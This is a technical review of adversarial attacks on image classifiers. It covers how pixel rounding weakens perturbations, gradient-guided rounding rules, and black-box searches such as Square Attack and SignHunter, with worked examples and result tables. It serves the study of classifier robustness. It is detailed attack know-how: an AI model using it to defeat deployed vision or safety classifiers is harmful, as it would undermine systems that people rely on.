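Rounding to the nearest integer ignores the classifier. Each fractional pixel value can be rounded up or down, so an image with n such values can be rounded in 2ⁿ ways. If the classifier correctly labels the image produced by nearest rounding, it may still misclassify one of the others. The methods below search for such an image without making the perturbation much larger.

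### Greedy search from the rounded image

Carlini and Wagner first round each pixel value to the nearest allowed value. If rounding damages the attack, they search for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time to a neighbouring allowed value. They say this search never failed for any of their attacks.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached its target on 100% of images when a search repaired the rounded image. When Bu and colleagues ran the attack without that search, 23% of images stayed adversarial after rounding. These were separate experiments, so the search may not account for the whole gap. Bu and colleagues also point out that Carlini and Wagner based their view of rounding as a slight problem on their own MNIST results.

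Carlini and Wagner don't explain how the search picks the next pixel value to change, though the choice affects how much computation the search needs. Trying every pixel value in both directions takes up to 1,568 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) for a single change to an MNIST image, and up to 536,406 for an image the size of Inception v3's input. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to narrow the search to a few promising values.

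### Rounding inside every iteration

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) can avoid a repair step at the end. Its quantised version rounds every pixel value to the nearest integer at the end of each iteration and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found. Every candidate is already a valid image, so saving the result as a PNG cannot undo the attack. DDN also computes the next gradient at the rounded image, which lets later steps correct some of the damage from rounding.

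Rounding interferes with DDN's control of the perturbation's length. In Bonnet and colleagues' tests, DDN lengthened or shortened the perturbation by 5% at each iteration, but rounding can change the length far more. By the earlier estimate for random directions, rounding shortens a perturbation with an RMS change of 0.2 grid steps by over 40%.

Bonnet and colleagues gave DDN and four other attacks 100 gradient computations each. They used their own rounding method for the other attacks and kept nearest rounding for DDN. DDN did worse than projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and on an ordinary ResNet-50 it did worse than even the iterative sign method.

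The starting lengths may help explain this. For the ordinary network, Bonnet and colleagues tried starting lengths of 100 and 500 grid steps. On a 299 by 299 colour image, a length of 100 is an RMS change of about 0.2 grid steps, so rounding to the nearest grid value would remove most of the changes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50R, they started at 1,000 and 5,000, where rounding matters much less.

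### Weighing distortion against the classifier's loss

Bonnet and colleagues' method rounds the attack's result once, without changing the attack itself. For each pixel value, it considers only the integers just above and below, and chooses between them based on how much each would enlarge the perturbation and how much it would help the attack.

To measure the effect on the attack, they use a loss equal to the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the wrong class that the attack was heading for. The loss is negative when the wrong class has overtaken the correct one. For each pixel value, let

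- u be its change before rounding, in grid steps
- g be the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel value, at the unrounded result
- v be its change after rounding, which is either ⌊u⌋ (u rounded down) or ⌈u⌉ (u rounded up)

The method picks the v with the lower cost:

v² + λg(v − u)

The term v² is the pixel value's share of the squared distortion. The term g(v − u) estimates how much rounding changes the loss, assuming the loss is linear over such a short distance. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the loss term. Each pixel value has its own two terms, so the program can round each value separately, making n simple choices instead of comparing 2ⁿ images.

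The rounding rule follows from comparing the two costs. Write c for ⌈u⌉, so that ⌊u⌋ is c − 1.

- Rounding up costs c² + λg(c − u).
- Rounding down costs (c − 1)² + λg(c − 1 − u).
- The first cost minus the second is 2c − 1 + λg.

Rounding up is at least as good when this difference is zero or less, so the rule is to **round up if 1 − 2⌈u⌉ ≥ λg and round down otherwise**.

When λ is 0, the gradient has no influence and every fractional value moves towards the original. If all the changes are smaller than one step, this restores the original image. When λ is very large, only the sign of g matters, and every value moves in whichever direction lowers the loss.

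The table applies the rule to four pixel values with λ = 6. The derivatives are much larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable.

| u | g | 1 − 2⌈u⌉ | λg | Result of the rule | Nearest rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

The rule moves the pixel values by (0.7, −0.4, −0.7, −0.6) from their unrounded positions. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding the results gives −0.63, so the linearised loss falls by that amount. Nearest rounding raises the loss by 0.37, because it removes three changes that were helping the attack and enlarges one that was hurting it. But the rule produces a squared distortion of 2, compared with 1 for nearest rounding.

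### Finding the smallest λ that works

A smaller λ may be enough. As λ rises from 0, pixel values switch one by one from the integer that gives less distortion to the integer that lowers the loss. Each switches when λ passes the ratio (1 − 2⌈u⌉)/g. In the example, the ratios are 2, 10, 5 and −3.3. The pixel value with the negative ratio never switches, because rounding it down gives both less distortion and a lower loss.

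| λ | Rounded perturbation | Squared distortion | Change in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | +0.07 |
| Between 2 and 5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.43 |
| Between 5 and 10 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | −0.63 |
| Above 10 | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 3 | −0.73 |

Suppose the attack stopped just past the boundary, with a loss of −0.05. Rounding with λ just above 2 would lower the loss to −0.48 and keep the image adversarial. Nearest rounding has the same squared distortion but would raise the loss to +0.32, so the attack would fail.

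Bonnet and colleagues sort the positive ratios and use a binary search to find the smallest one that gives an adversarial image. Each test rounds the image with one value of λ and runs the network on it. About three quarters of the pixel values in their images had a positive ratio, or roughly 200,000 values in a 299 by 299 colour image. Eighteen halvings can search a list of 262,144, and in their ImageNet tests the search never needed more than 18 forward passes. (They also restate the rounding rule in terms of the ratio, but that version holds only when g is positive. A negative g reverses the inequality.)

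Bonnet and colleagues use the gradient only to choose and rank the roundings, and run forward passes through the network to test which ones work. The linearised loss would make these passes unnecessary, but they found that it was often a poor estimate for ResNet-18 and the ordinary ResNet-50. The estimate was much better for ResNet-50R.

The binary search assumes that a larger λ always lowers the loss. This is true of the linearised loss but not necessarily of the real one, so the search can miss a smaller λ that would have worked.

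### Results on three ImageNet classifiers

Bonnet and colleagues tested the method on the same 1,000 competition images as before. ResNet-18 labelled 84.1% of the unaltered images correctly, ResNet-50 92.7% and ResNet-50R 69.1%. For each attack, they plotted its success rate against the RMS change it needed.

Nearest rounding ruined this trade-off on ResNet-18, and their method almost restored it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, projected gradient descent and the iterative sign method did slightly worse than without rounding, while the fast gradient sign method improved. The attacks kept their usual order, with Carlini–Wagner first and the fast gradient sign method last, but the differences between them became tiny. Much of the more elaborate attacks' advantage on this network came from perturbations too fine for an image file to store.

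At an RMS change of 0.4 grid steps, the fast gradient sign method fooled about 10 percentage points more of the images with the rounding method than without any rounding. Rounding can strengthen the attack because it uses the gradient at the attacked image, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the original image. When Bonnet and colleagues rounded purely by the gradient at the attacked image, about half the pixel values returned to their original values, which means that about half the derivatives had changed sign. Rounding can therefore undo changes that no longer help, much as another iteration of the attack would.

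The ordinary ResNet-50 gave similar results. Without rounding, the fast gradient sign method needed changes of more than one step to fool the model on 90% of images. With the rounding method, its success rate passed 90% at an RMS change of 0.5. On ResNet-50R, the rounding method preserved or improved the results of all the attacks.

Bonnet and colleagues also show four images attacked with projected gradient descent, chosen from the cases where the distortion was most visible. The table gives the RMS change after rounding, in grid steps.

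| Image | ResNet-50, nearest | ResNet-50, their method | ResNet-50R, nearest | ResNet-50R, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

All eight images rounded with their method fooled the classifier. Only one of the eight rounded to the nearest integer did, the zebra on ResNet-50R. Their method produced a larger perturbation than nearest rounding on the ordinary network and a slightly smaller one on ResNet-50R. It can be smaller because the method moves a pixel value towards the original unless the loss is better in the other direction.

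Most of the roundings that helped the attack did not add distortion. For projected gradient descent against ResNet-18, 26.1% of the pixel values had a rounding that reduced both distortion and loss, and only another 4.5% had one that reduced the loss but increased distortion. On ResNet-50R, the share that reduced the loss but increased distortion was 16.7%.

### Improving DDN and extending the rule

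The same rule can replace nearest rounding inside DDN. At each iteration, Bonnet and colleagues choose λ so that the rounded perturbation has roughly the length DDN schedules. The search for λ only requires calculating the rounded perturbation's length, so it needs no forward passes, and each iteration still uses only one gradient.

They compared this version with the original quantised DDN and with an unquantised DDN that applied their rule once at the end. Applying the rule in every iteration worked best, and the original did worst. Rounding early can therefore work, since later iterations can compensate for it, but rounding to the nearest value loses much of the benefit.

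The rule so far allows only two integers for each pixel value and measures distortion by squared change. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) relaxes both restrictions. It lets each value move to any of d neighbouring integers, where d is even. For a change of 0.3, d = 2 allows 0 and 1, while d = 4 allows −1, 0, 1 and 2. In the earlier example with λ = 8, the first pixel value would move by 2 with d = 4, but could move by only 1 under the original rule.

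They also replaced squared distortion with costs from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. These costs estimate how easily a statistical detector would notice each change. One of them divides the squared change by an estimate of the local variance, which makes changes cheaper in textured areas than in smooth ones. The program can still treat pixel values separately, comparing d options for each. (The printed cost formula reverses the sign of the loss term. The approximation that precedes it has the correct sign.)

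The 2022 follow-up, *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, presents the method as an add-on for any white-box attack on any model and introduces a control on the L∞ distance. Rounding to one of two neighbouring integers cannot exceed a whole-number budget, but it can exceed a fractional one by turning a permitted change of 7.5 steps into 8. Allowing more than two integers can exceed either kind of budget. Bonnet and colleagues also report that their adversarial JPEGs challenge defences based on JPEG compression.

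### The 2024 method

*DMS* (for "Do More Steps") splits the repair into two stages. The first rounds every fractional pixel value in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label. Applied to the four-value example, it would give (1, 1, −1, 0), with a squared distortion of 3. This is Bonnet and colleagues' rule with a very large λ, apart from the choice of loss. (The printed formula uses the loss for the adversarial label, which would make the rule work backwards. The explanation makes it clear that the attack is meant to push the image away from its correct label.)

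If the image still gets the correct label, the method moves on to a second stage:

1. Add 1 to every pixel value to make a comparison image.
2. Compute the gradient at several points on the straight line between the comparison image and the current one, and average the results.
3. Use the average to score each pixel value, and add 1 to the 20% with the best scores.
4. Repeat the procedure with subtraction.

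This technique, called integrated gradients, normally explains a classifier's decision by comparing the image with a black one. Here the two images are only one grid step apart, so the average gradient between them describes the effect of a full step better than the gradient at a single point does.

The second stage can change up to 40% of the pixel values by a full grid step. At that limit, these changes alone have an RMS of 0.63 steps, about twice that of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings in Bu and colleagues' tests. *DMS* argues that this has little effect on visibility overall, because the second stage runs only in the rare cases where the first fails.

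The tests used 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in a hundred classes. They compared the method with rounding every value down, to the nearest integer, or up. The table shows success rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which ordinary rounding weakened the most.

| Network and images | Down | Nearest | Up | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
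| Inception v3, CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 24.1% | 87.8% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 73.2% | 92.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 94.3% | 73.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 82.0% | 24.6% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 79.0% | 27.2% | 79.2% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 75.3% | 33.7% | 74.1% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

For the other six attacks on ImageNet, the three ordinary rules gave success rates between 85% and 99%, and the full method gave at least 99.4%. The first stage accounts for most of the improvement, and the second adds at most about three percentage points in the table.

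Rounding everything down or up did much better than nearest rounding, even though neither rule uses the network. This is probably because one-way rounding leaves a larger perturbation. Nearest rounding erases a change of −0.1, while rounding down turns it into −1. Either one-way rule erases about half of the small changes but enlarges the other half to a full step.

Success rates alone therefore cannot show which method rounds best, because some methods may succeed more often by distorting the image more. Bonnet and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing success at equal distortion, but *DMS* did not include their method among its baselines. When Bonnet and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on ResNet-18, rounding purely by the gradient usually left an RMS change of about 0.7 grid steps, while the smallest λ that worked fooled many images at 0.4. *DMS*'s first stage probably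 makes many perturbations larger than necessary.

### Gradients, queries and black-box attacks

The methods differ in what they require beyond the attack itself.

| Method | Extra gradients | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner search | None required, though one would help | One for each change it tests |
| DDN, quantised | None | None |
| Bonnet and colleagues' rule | One | Up to 18 in their ImageNet tests |
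| *DMS* | One, plus two sets for the second stage | At least one, to check the first stage |

A gradient takes about twice as long to compute as a forward pass, so Bonnet and colleagues' rule takes about as long as 20 forward passes. This adds roughly 10% to the running time of an attack that computes 100 gradients. A white-box attacker therefore has little reason to accept the losses from nearest rounding.

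A black-box attacker has no direct access to the gradient. Estimating it by changing one pixel value at a time would take 268,203 queries for an image the size of Inception v3's input, while NES-PGD averaged 12,470 queries for an entire attack in Bu and colleagues' tests. Reusing an estimate from early in the attack is also risky, because about half the derivatives changed sign after a single step in the ResNet-18 test.

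The binary search for λ takes at most 18 queries and only requires checking whether the label is still wrong, so it is not the obstacle. An attacker could therefore rank the pixel values with a rough gradient estimate and use the queries to discard roundings that are no longer adversarial. The ranking would be less reliable, so the attack would probably need a larger perturbation or fail more often.

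The gradient can also be computed on a network other than the target, but such a gradient was evidently a poor guide to rounding for the target. *DMS* tested this with four source networks and twelve attacks, and its rounding method raised success rates on the target networks by only about one percentage point on average. With Inception v3 as the source, AdvGAN gained the most, rising from about 42.6% to 45.3%.

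The greedy search can run without gradients, but it may then need thousands of queries to find one useful change. It also needs the class probabilities. If the classifier returns only a label, most single-step changes leave that label unchanged, so the search cannot identify which of them moved the image closer to the decision boundary.

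## Attacks that search only among allowed pixel values

The best rounding methods need a gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Such an attacker can avoid rounding by submitting only images with whole-number pixel values. Several attacks do this and can still change every pixel value by up to ε. Some allow every integer in that range, and others allow only its two ends.

### A search over integer perturbations

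Bu and colleagues designed an attack for classifiers that return class probabilities. A classifier that accepts only whole-number pixel values has no gradient, so they search by sampling. They score each perturbation by querying the classifier. The score is 0 if the altered image fools the classifier. Otherwise it is 1 minus the probability of the target class or, in an untargeted attack, 1 minus the second-highest probability. With their settings for ImageNet, the attack works like this:

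1. Draw five random perturbations whose entries are integers between −ε and ε, and score them.
2. Put the two with the lowest scores in a "good" group and the other three in a "bad" group.
3. Copy a random member of the good group and choose 10 of its entries at random.
4. For each chosen entry, narrow the range of allowed integers, moving away from the side where most of the bad group lies.
5. Draw a new integer from each narrowed range.
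6. Reset the ranges and repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are three new perturbations.
7. Score the new perturbations, keep the best five of the eight, and return to step 2 unless one has succeeded.

Suppose ε is 10, the copied entry is 3, and the bad group has 7, 9 and −4 at the same position. Two of the three are higher than 3, so the attack lowers the upper limit to a random integer between 3 and 7, say 5. It then draws the new entry from the range −10 to 5. Three bad perturbations are weak evidence about any single entry, so much of the progress probably comes from step 7, which discards changes that don't help.

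For ImageNet, the attack searches for a perturbation of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarges it to 299 by 299, which cuts the number of entries to search from 268,203 to 30,000. Bu and colleagues mention bilinear resizing as one way to enlarge it. This method averages neighbouring entries and can produce fractions, so the program would have to round the result before querying the classifier. That rounding cannot undo a successful attack, because success is judged on the rounded image.

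In one example with ε = 20, the classifier labelled a photograph of a flamingo as a hook after 388 rounds, or about 1,170 queries at three per round.

### Comparison with gradient attacks

Bu and colleagues compared their attack with white-box methods on 100 ImageNet images and 200 MNIST images. The budget was 10 grid steps for Inception v3 and 64 for LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. Each attack targeted the class with the 11th-highest probability on ImageNet or the 4th-highest on MNIST. The table gives true success rates.

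| Attack | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79% | 9% | 97% | 84% |
| Basic iterative | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L∞ on ImageNet) | 68% | 24% | 88% | 75% |
| Carlini–Wagner with repair search | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Integer search | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image in all four tests before its results were rounded to allowed pixel values, so rounding caused its failures. The basic iterative method also follows gradients, but Bu and colleagues chose its step size to avoid rounding losses. It did as well as the integer search, apart from differences of one and three percentage points on ImageNet, which amount to one and three images. Restricting the search to integers therefore gave no advantage over a gradient attack with a suitable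 step size.

The sign method's rates on ImageNet were low because a single step was often too crude, especially when the attack had to produce a particular label. The method lost nothing to rounding.

The integer search is useful because it gets similar results without access to the network's internals. However, it needs an average of 4,746 queries for an untargeted ImageNet attack, whereas the iterative method needs only 12 gradient computations for a perturbation budget of 10, according to the formula that Kurakin and colleagues used.

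### Comparison with other black-box attacks

The next table shows success rates before and after rounding on the same ImageNet images, and the average number of queries. AutoZOOM is a variant of ZOO that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to search a smaller space. The rates differ from those in the 20-tool study, which used different settings.

| Attack | Untargeted, before → after | Queries | Targeted, before → after | Queries |
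|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 89% → 5% | 85,368 | 69% → 5% | 203,683 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% → 57% | 2,224 | 95% → 43% | 14,322 |
| NES-PGD | 100% → 77% | 4,741 | 100% → 47% | 13,421 |
| Bandits | 100% → 12% | 4,595 | – | – |
| GenAttack | 100% → 93% | 4,008 | 100% → 84% | 12,369 |
| Integer search | 99% → 99% | 4,746 | 96% → 96% | 12,740 |

The integer search has the highest true success rate in both tests, but its query counts are unremarkable. The counts for the other attacks include successes that rounding later undid. Dividing each count by the share of successes that survived rounding gives the number of queries per valid adversarial image. For untargeted attacks, this is about 4,300 for GenAttack, 6,200 for NES-PGD and 38,000 for Bandits, so GenAttack still needs slightly fewer queries than the integer search.

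For targeted attacks, GenAttack's query count rises to about 14,700, compared with an average of 12,740 for the integer search. The integer search's lead is uncertain because four of its hundred targeted searches failed, and a failed search can use up to 90,000 queries. If the reported average excludes failures, including them could cancel the lead.

AutoZOOM's query count was low partly because it had a looser limit on perturbation size. It works with L2 distance, so Bu and colleagues gave it an L2 limit of 20, roughly the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 steps. The integer search's untargeted perturbations averaged only 8.33. When Bu and colleagues lowered AutoZOOM's limit to 12, it needed 4,971 queries.

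An L2 distance of 8.33 corresponds to an RMS change of about 4.1 grid steps, compared with 6.4 for GenAttack and 9.5 for Bandits. The search itself may have little to do with this lower figure, because the final perturbation is about the size one would expect from the random start. Random integers between −10 and 10 have an RMS of 6.1, and enlarging the perturbation threefold with bilinear resizing would reduce that to about 4.

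The attack also fooled HGD, the winning defence in the NIPS 2017 competition, on all 100 images with a budget of 32 steps. Bu and colleagues attribute that budget to the competition, but the largest budget there was 16 steps, so the attack was allowed changes twice as large as HGD had to withstand in the competition.

### Why the best perturbation often lies at a corner

With a budget of ε = 10, each pixel value can take up to 21 integer values. Other attacks only try changing each value by −ε or +ε. If only two pixel values can change, the allowed perturbations form a square, and these attacks consider only its four corners. With n pixel values, there are 2ⁿ corners.

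The reason for looking only there is the linear argument from the first section: if the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the best perturbation moves each value as far as the budget allows. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, apply it to the loss of a neural network. Near the original image, the loss is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) writes out the resulting problem:

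- maximise (altered image) · (gradient)
- subject to −ε ≤ altered value − original value ≤ ε for every pixel value

This is a linear programme with a bounded set of options, so it has an optimal solution at a corner. The fast gradient sign method solves it once, using the gradient at the original image. Projected gradient descent in effect solves it again at each step with a new gradient.

Curvature can move the optimum away from the corners. Suppose changing one pixel value by u steps raises the loss by 6u − u², and u must lie between −4 and 4. The loss rises most at u = 3, by 9, compared with 8 at the better corner, u = 4. If the gain is 6u + u² instead, the loss curves upwards and the corner u = 4 is best. The best value lies inside the range only when the gain levels off and then falls within it.

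Interactions between pixel values can also make the best perturbation hard to find, even when it is at a corner. If changes u and v raise the loss by u × v, the best perturbations are (4, 4) and (−4, −4), which are both corners. But the gradient at the original image is zero, and the right sign for each change depends on the sign of the other.

Moon and colleagues checked where the optimum tends to lie by running projected gradient descent to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack could change each pixel value by any amount from −8 to +8, and most changes ended at one of those two limits. Results on ImageNet were similar. An attacker also needs only enough loss to change the label, not the highest possible loss, so missing an optimum inside the range should matter mainly when the allowed change is small.

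A budget of 8 steps keeps every corner on the pixel grid. The usual ImageNet budget of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, so the tests below that use it produce arrays that are not valid images. Rounding 12.75 to 13 would probably not undo the attack.

### Searching the corners in blocks

Moon and colleagues treat the attack as a choice of which pixel values get +ε and which get −ε. There are too many combinations to try, so they use a local search. It starts with −ε everywhere and repeatedly changes one value to +ε, each time picking the one that raises the loss most, until no change raises it. It then goes through the values at +ε and changes back any for which this raises the loss.

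Two shortcuts make this search practical. The first is to switch whole blocks of pixels at once. On ImageNet, the search starts with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels in a 256 by 256 perturbation, which gives 192 blocks across the three colour channels. If no combination of these blocks works, the search splits each block into four and continues from the best result so far. The program enlarges the perturbation to 299 by 299 by copying the nearest value, which keeps every entry at −ε or +ε.

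The second shortcut reuses old measurements. The search keeps a list of blocks ordered by how much each one raised the loss when last tested. It retests only the block at the top and accepts the switch if that block still ranks first.

Reusing measurements is safe if a block's benefit can only shrink as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that submodularity doesn't hold in general. Switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −ε but by 1.43 if the first is at +ε. An old measurement of a block's benefit can therefore be too low. In practice, the full local search reached a slightly higher loss than projected gradient descent on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

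The table gives success rates, with average queries in brackets. NES is the attack listed earlier as NES-PGD.

| Test | White-box PGD | NES | Bandits | Block search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network, ε = 8 steps | 47.2% | 29.5% (2,872) | 38.6% (1,877) | 48.0% (1,261) |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.9% | 80.3% (1,660) | 94.9% (1,030) | 98.5% (722) |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 99.5% | 48.2% (3,598) | 72.4% (2,318) | 81.3% (2,141) |
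| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 100% | 99.7% (16,284) | 92.3% (26,421) | 99.9% (7,485) |

The block search beat both gradient-estimating attacks in every test. Those two attacks can use values between the corners, but they differ from the block search in other ways too, so the results don't show how much the restriction to corners helped. Moon and colleagues also note that the block search has only one setting to tune, the initial block size. Gradient estimation needs step sizes and other settings that can strongly affect the results.

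At ε = 0.01, the block search trails white-box PGD by 18 percentage points. The limit of 10,000 queries seems a more likely reason than the restriction to corners, since PGD's solutions on ImageNet were also mostly at corners.

### Flipping signs

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, an attack that tries to recover only the signs of the gradient, which are all that the fast gradient sign method uses. SignHunter starts with a random sign for each pixel value. It flips all the signs, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values, and reverses any flip that lowers the loss.

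The table follows this procedure for the four weights used earlier, (2, −1, 1, −3), with a budget of 4 steps.

| Signs flipped | Signs tested | Score gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | + + + + | −4 | – |
| All | − − − − | 4 | Keep |
| First half | + + − − | 12 | Keep |
| Second half | + + + + | −4 | Reverse |
| First value | − + − − | −4 | Reverse |
| Second value | + − − − | 20 | Keep |
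| Third value | + − + − | 28 | Keep |
| Fourth value | + − + + | 4 | Reverse |

The search ends at (4, −4, 4, −4), the best possible perturbation, after eight queries (2n for n = 4). Flipping the values one at a time would take only n + 1 queries, but the large early flips often fix many signs at once. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that, after about 2n queries, SignHunter is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method if the loss is close to linear over the distance tested.

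On ImageNet, 2n is 536,406, far more than the 10,000 queries they allowed. Most attacks can stop much sooner because they don't need every sign. In a separate test, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the signs correctly for only the 30% of pixel values with the largest derivatives and chose the rest at random. This made networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mislabel about 70% of images. With ε = 0.3, SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST network on all 1,000 images, using an average of 12 queries per image.

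SignHunter was also nearly as effective as white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a public challenge. With a budget of 8 steps and 5,000 queries, it reduced accuracy to 47.16%, compared with 44.71% for the best white-box attack at the time.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly leave open whether searching the corners is always enough. Their attack can move off the corners because, after a full pass through the signs, it starts again from the altered image with steps of ε. A value at +ε that moves down then returns to its original level. On the corresponding MNIST challenge, the loss dipped after each full pass, and they suspect that moving off the corners was the reason. They suggest steps of 2ε, which would take a value from one end of its range to the other.

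### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced the systematic search with random guesses. Their L∞ attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of −ε or +ε in every colour channel. It then repeats a simple step:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. Set each colour channel within it to −ε or +ε at random.
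3. Query the classifier, and keep the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 67 by 67 pixels for Inception v3. The area halves at fixed points, so with a limit of 10,000 queries the last squares are about 4 pixels wide.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose early layers apply small filters across the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. With 36 pixels to change and 3 by 3 filters, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 complete windows, while a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10.

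Tests on ResNet-50 support this design. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels in a square took 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square cut this to 73. All three versions used the striped start and fooled the network on every image, so the reduction in queries came entirely from how they chose among the corners.

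The next table compares untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05. The block search figures come from Moon and colleagues' own test on a larger set of images.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Block search | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of its successful attacks.

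Random search can also help against defences that make gradients uninformative (gradient masking). On one MNIST network with such a defence, a single run of projected gradient descent left 62.4% of images correctly classified. Square Attack left 6.1%, close to the 4.1% left by projected gradient descent with 10,000 restarts.

The corner argument depends on the L∞ budget. SignHunter also works with an L2 budget, but must then spread the change evenly. With an L2 budget of 3 on MNIST, it can change each of the 784 pixels by only 0.107, while an attack that chose its values freely could change ten pixels by 0.95 each. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack a separate L2 version that concentrates changes in small areas. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an L2 budget of 2.5, this version reduced accuracy to 2.4%, while SignHunter left it at 94.9%.

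These rankings date from 2019 and come from tests on networks that were already several years old. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents a black-box attack based on a greedy algorithm, still cites both the block search and Square Attack, but the older results don't establish how those two attacks compare with recent ones.

### Feature-guided changes to 0 or 255

The corner attacks use the ends of a range around each original value. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) instead sets the pixels it changes to the lowest or highest value available. SafeCV, the tool mentioned in the first section, uses this method.

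The method chooses pixels using SIFT rather than the network's gradients. SIFT is a standard algorithm that finds distinctive light or dark areas and records the position, size and strength of each. The method uses these records to build a saliency map that favours pixels near strong features, on the theory that parts of an image that stand out to people also matter to the classifier.

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players. The first picks a feature, and the second picks pixels near it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible sequences of moves by trying many continuations and spending more time on those that have gone well. A sequence earns a higher reward if it reaches an adversarial image closer to the original.

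In theory, the search converges on the closest adversarial image that these moves can produce, but Wicker and colleagues stopped it after a minute per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With that limit, they reported results competitive with existing attacks. Changing a few pixels to their maximum value also made YOLO, a system that detects objects in photographs, misidentify a traffic light.

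## Extreme and continuous values in few-pixel attacks

Some attacks limit how many pixels they change instead of how much each pixel changes. Most of those below use a fixed limit, k, and can give each chosen pixel any colour. The attacker must then choose which pixels to change and what values to give them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so with k = 20 there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of pixels. If every channel must be set to 0 or 255, each pixel has eight possible colours, and a set of 20 pixels can be coloured in about 10¹⁸ ways, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ when all 256 levels per channel are allowed. Restricting the values does not change the number of possible pixel sets.

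Gradient methods are better at finding pixel values than at choosing which pixels to change. If two perturbations each change 20 pixels and have none in common, their average changes 40, which exceeds a budget of 20. With a budget of k pixels, a method that moves in small steps must repeatedly reduce the perturbation to k pixels, usually by keeping the k largest changes. A pixel that has only just started to change is rarely among them, so the attack tends to keep the pixels it already has.

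### Random pixels with random extreme values

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, avoided gradients altogether. Their black-box attack needs only the classifier's scores:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one of the eight extreme colours at random.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of other pixels, again in random extreme colours.
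3. Query the classifier, and keep the new set only if the loss has improved.
4. Repeat, replacing fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative.

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. With k = 150, it fooled VGG-16 on every image that the network had labelled correctly, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. The table shows the share of all images that the network mislabelled with k = 50, about 0.1% of the pixels, including those it got wrong before the attack.

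| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD₀ | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | Black-box, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

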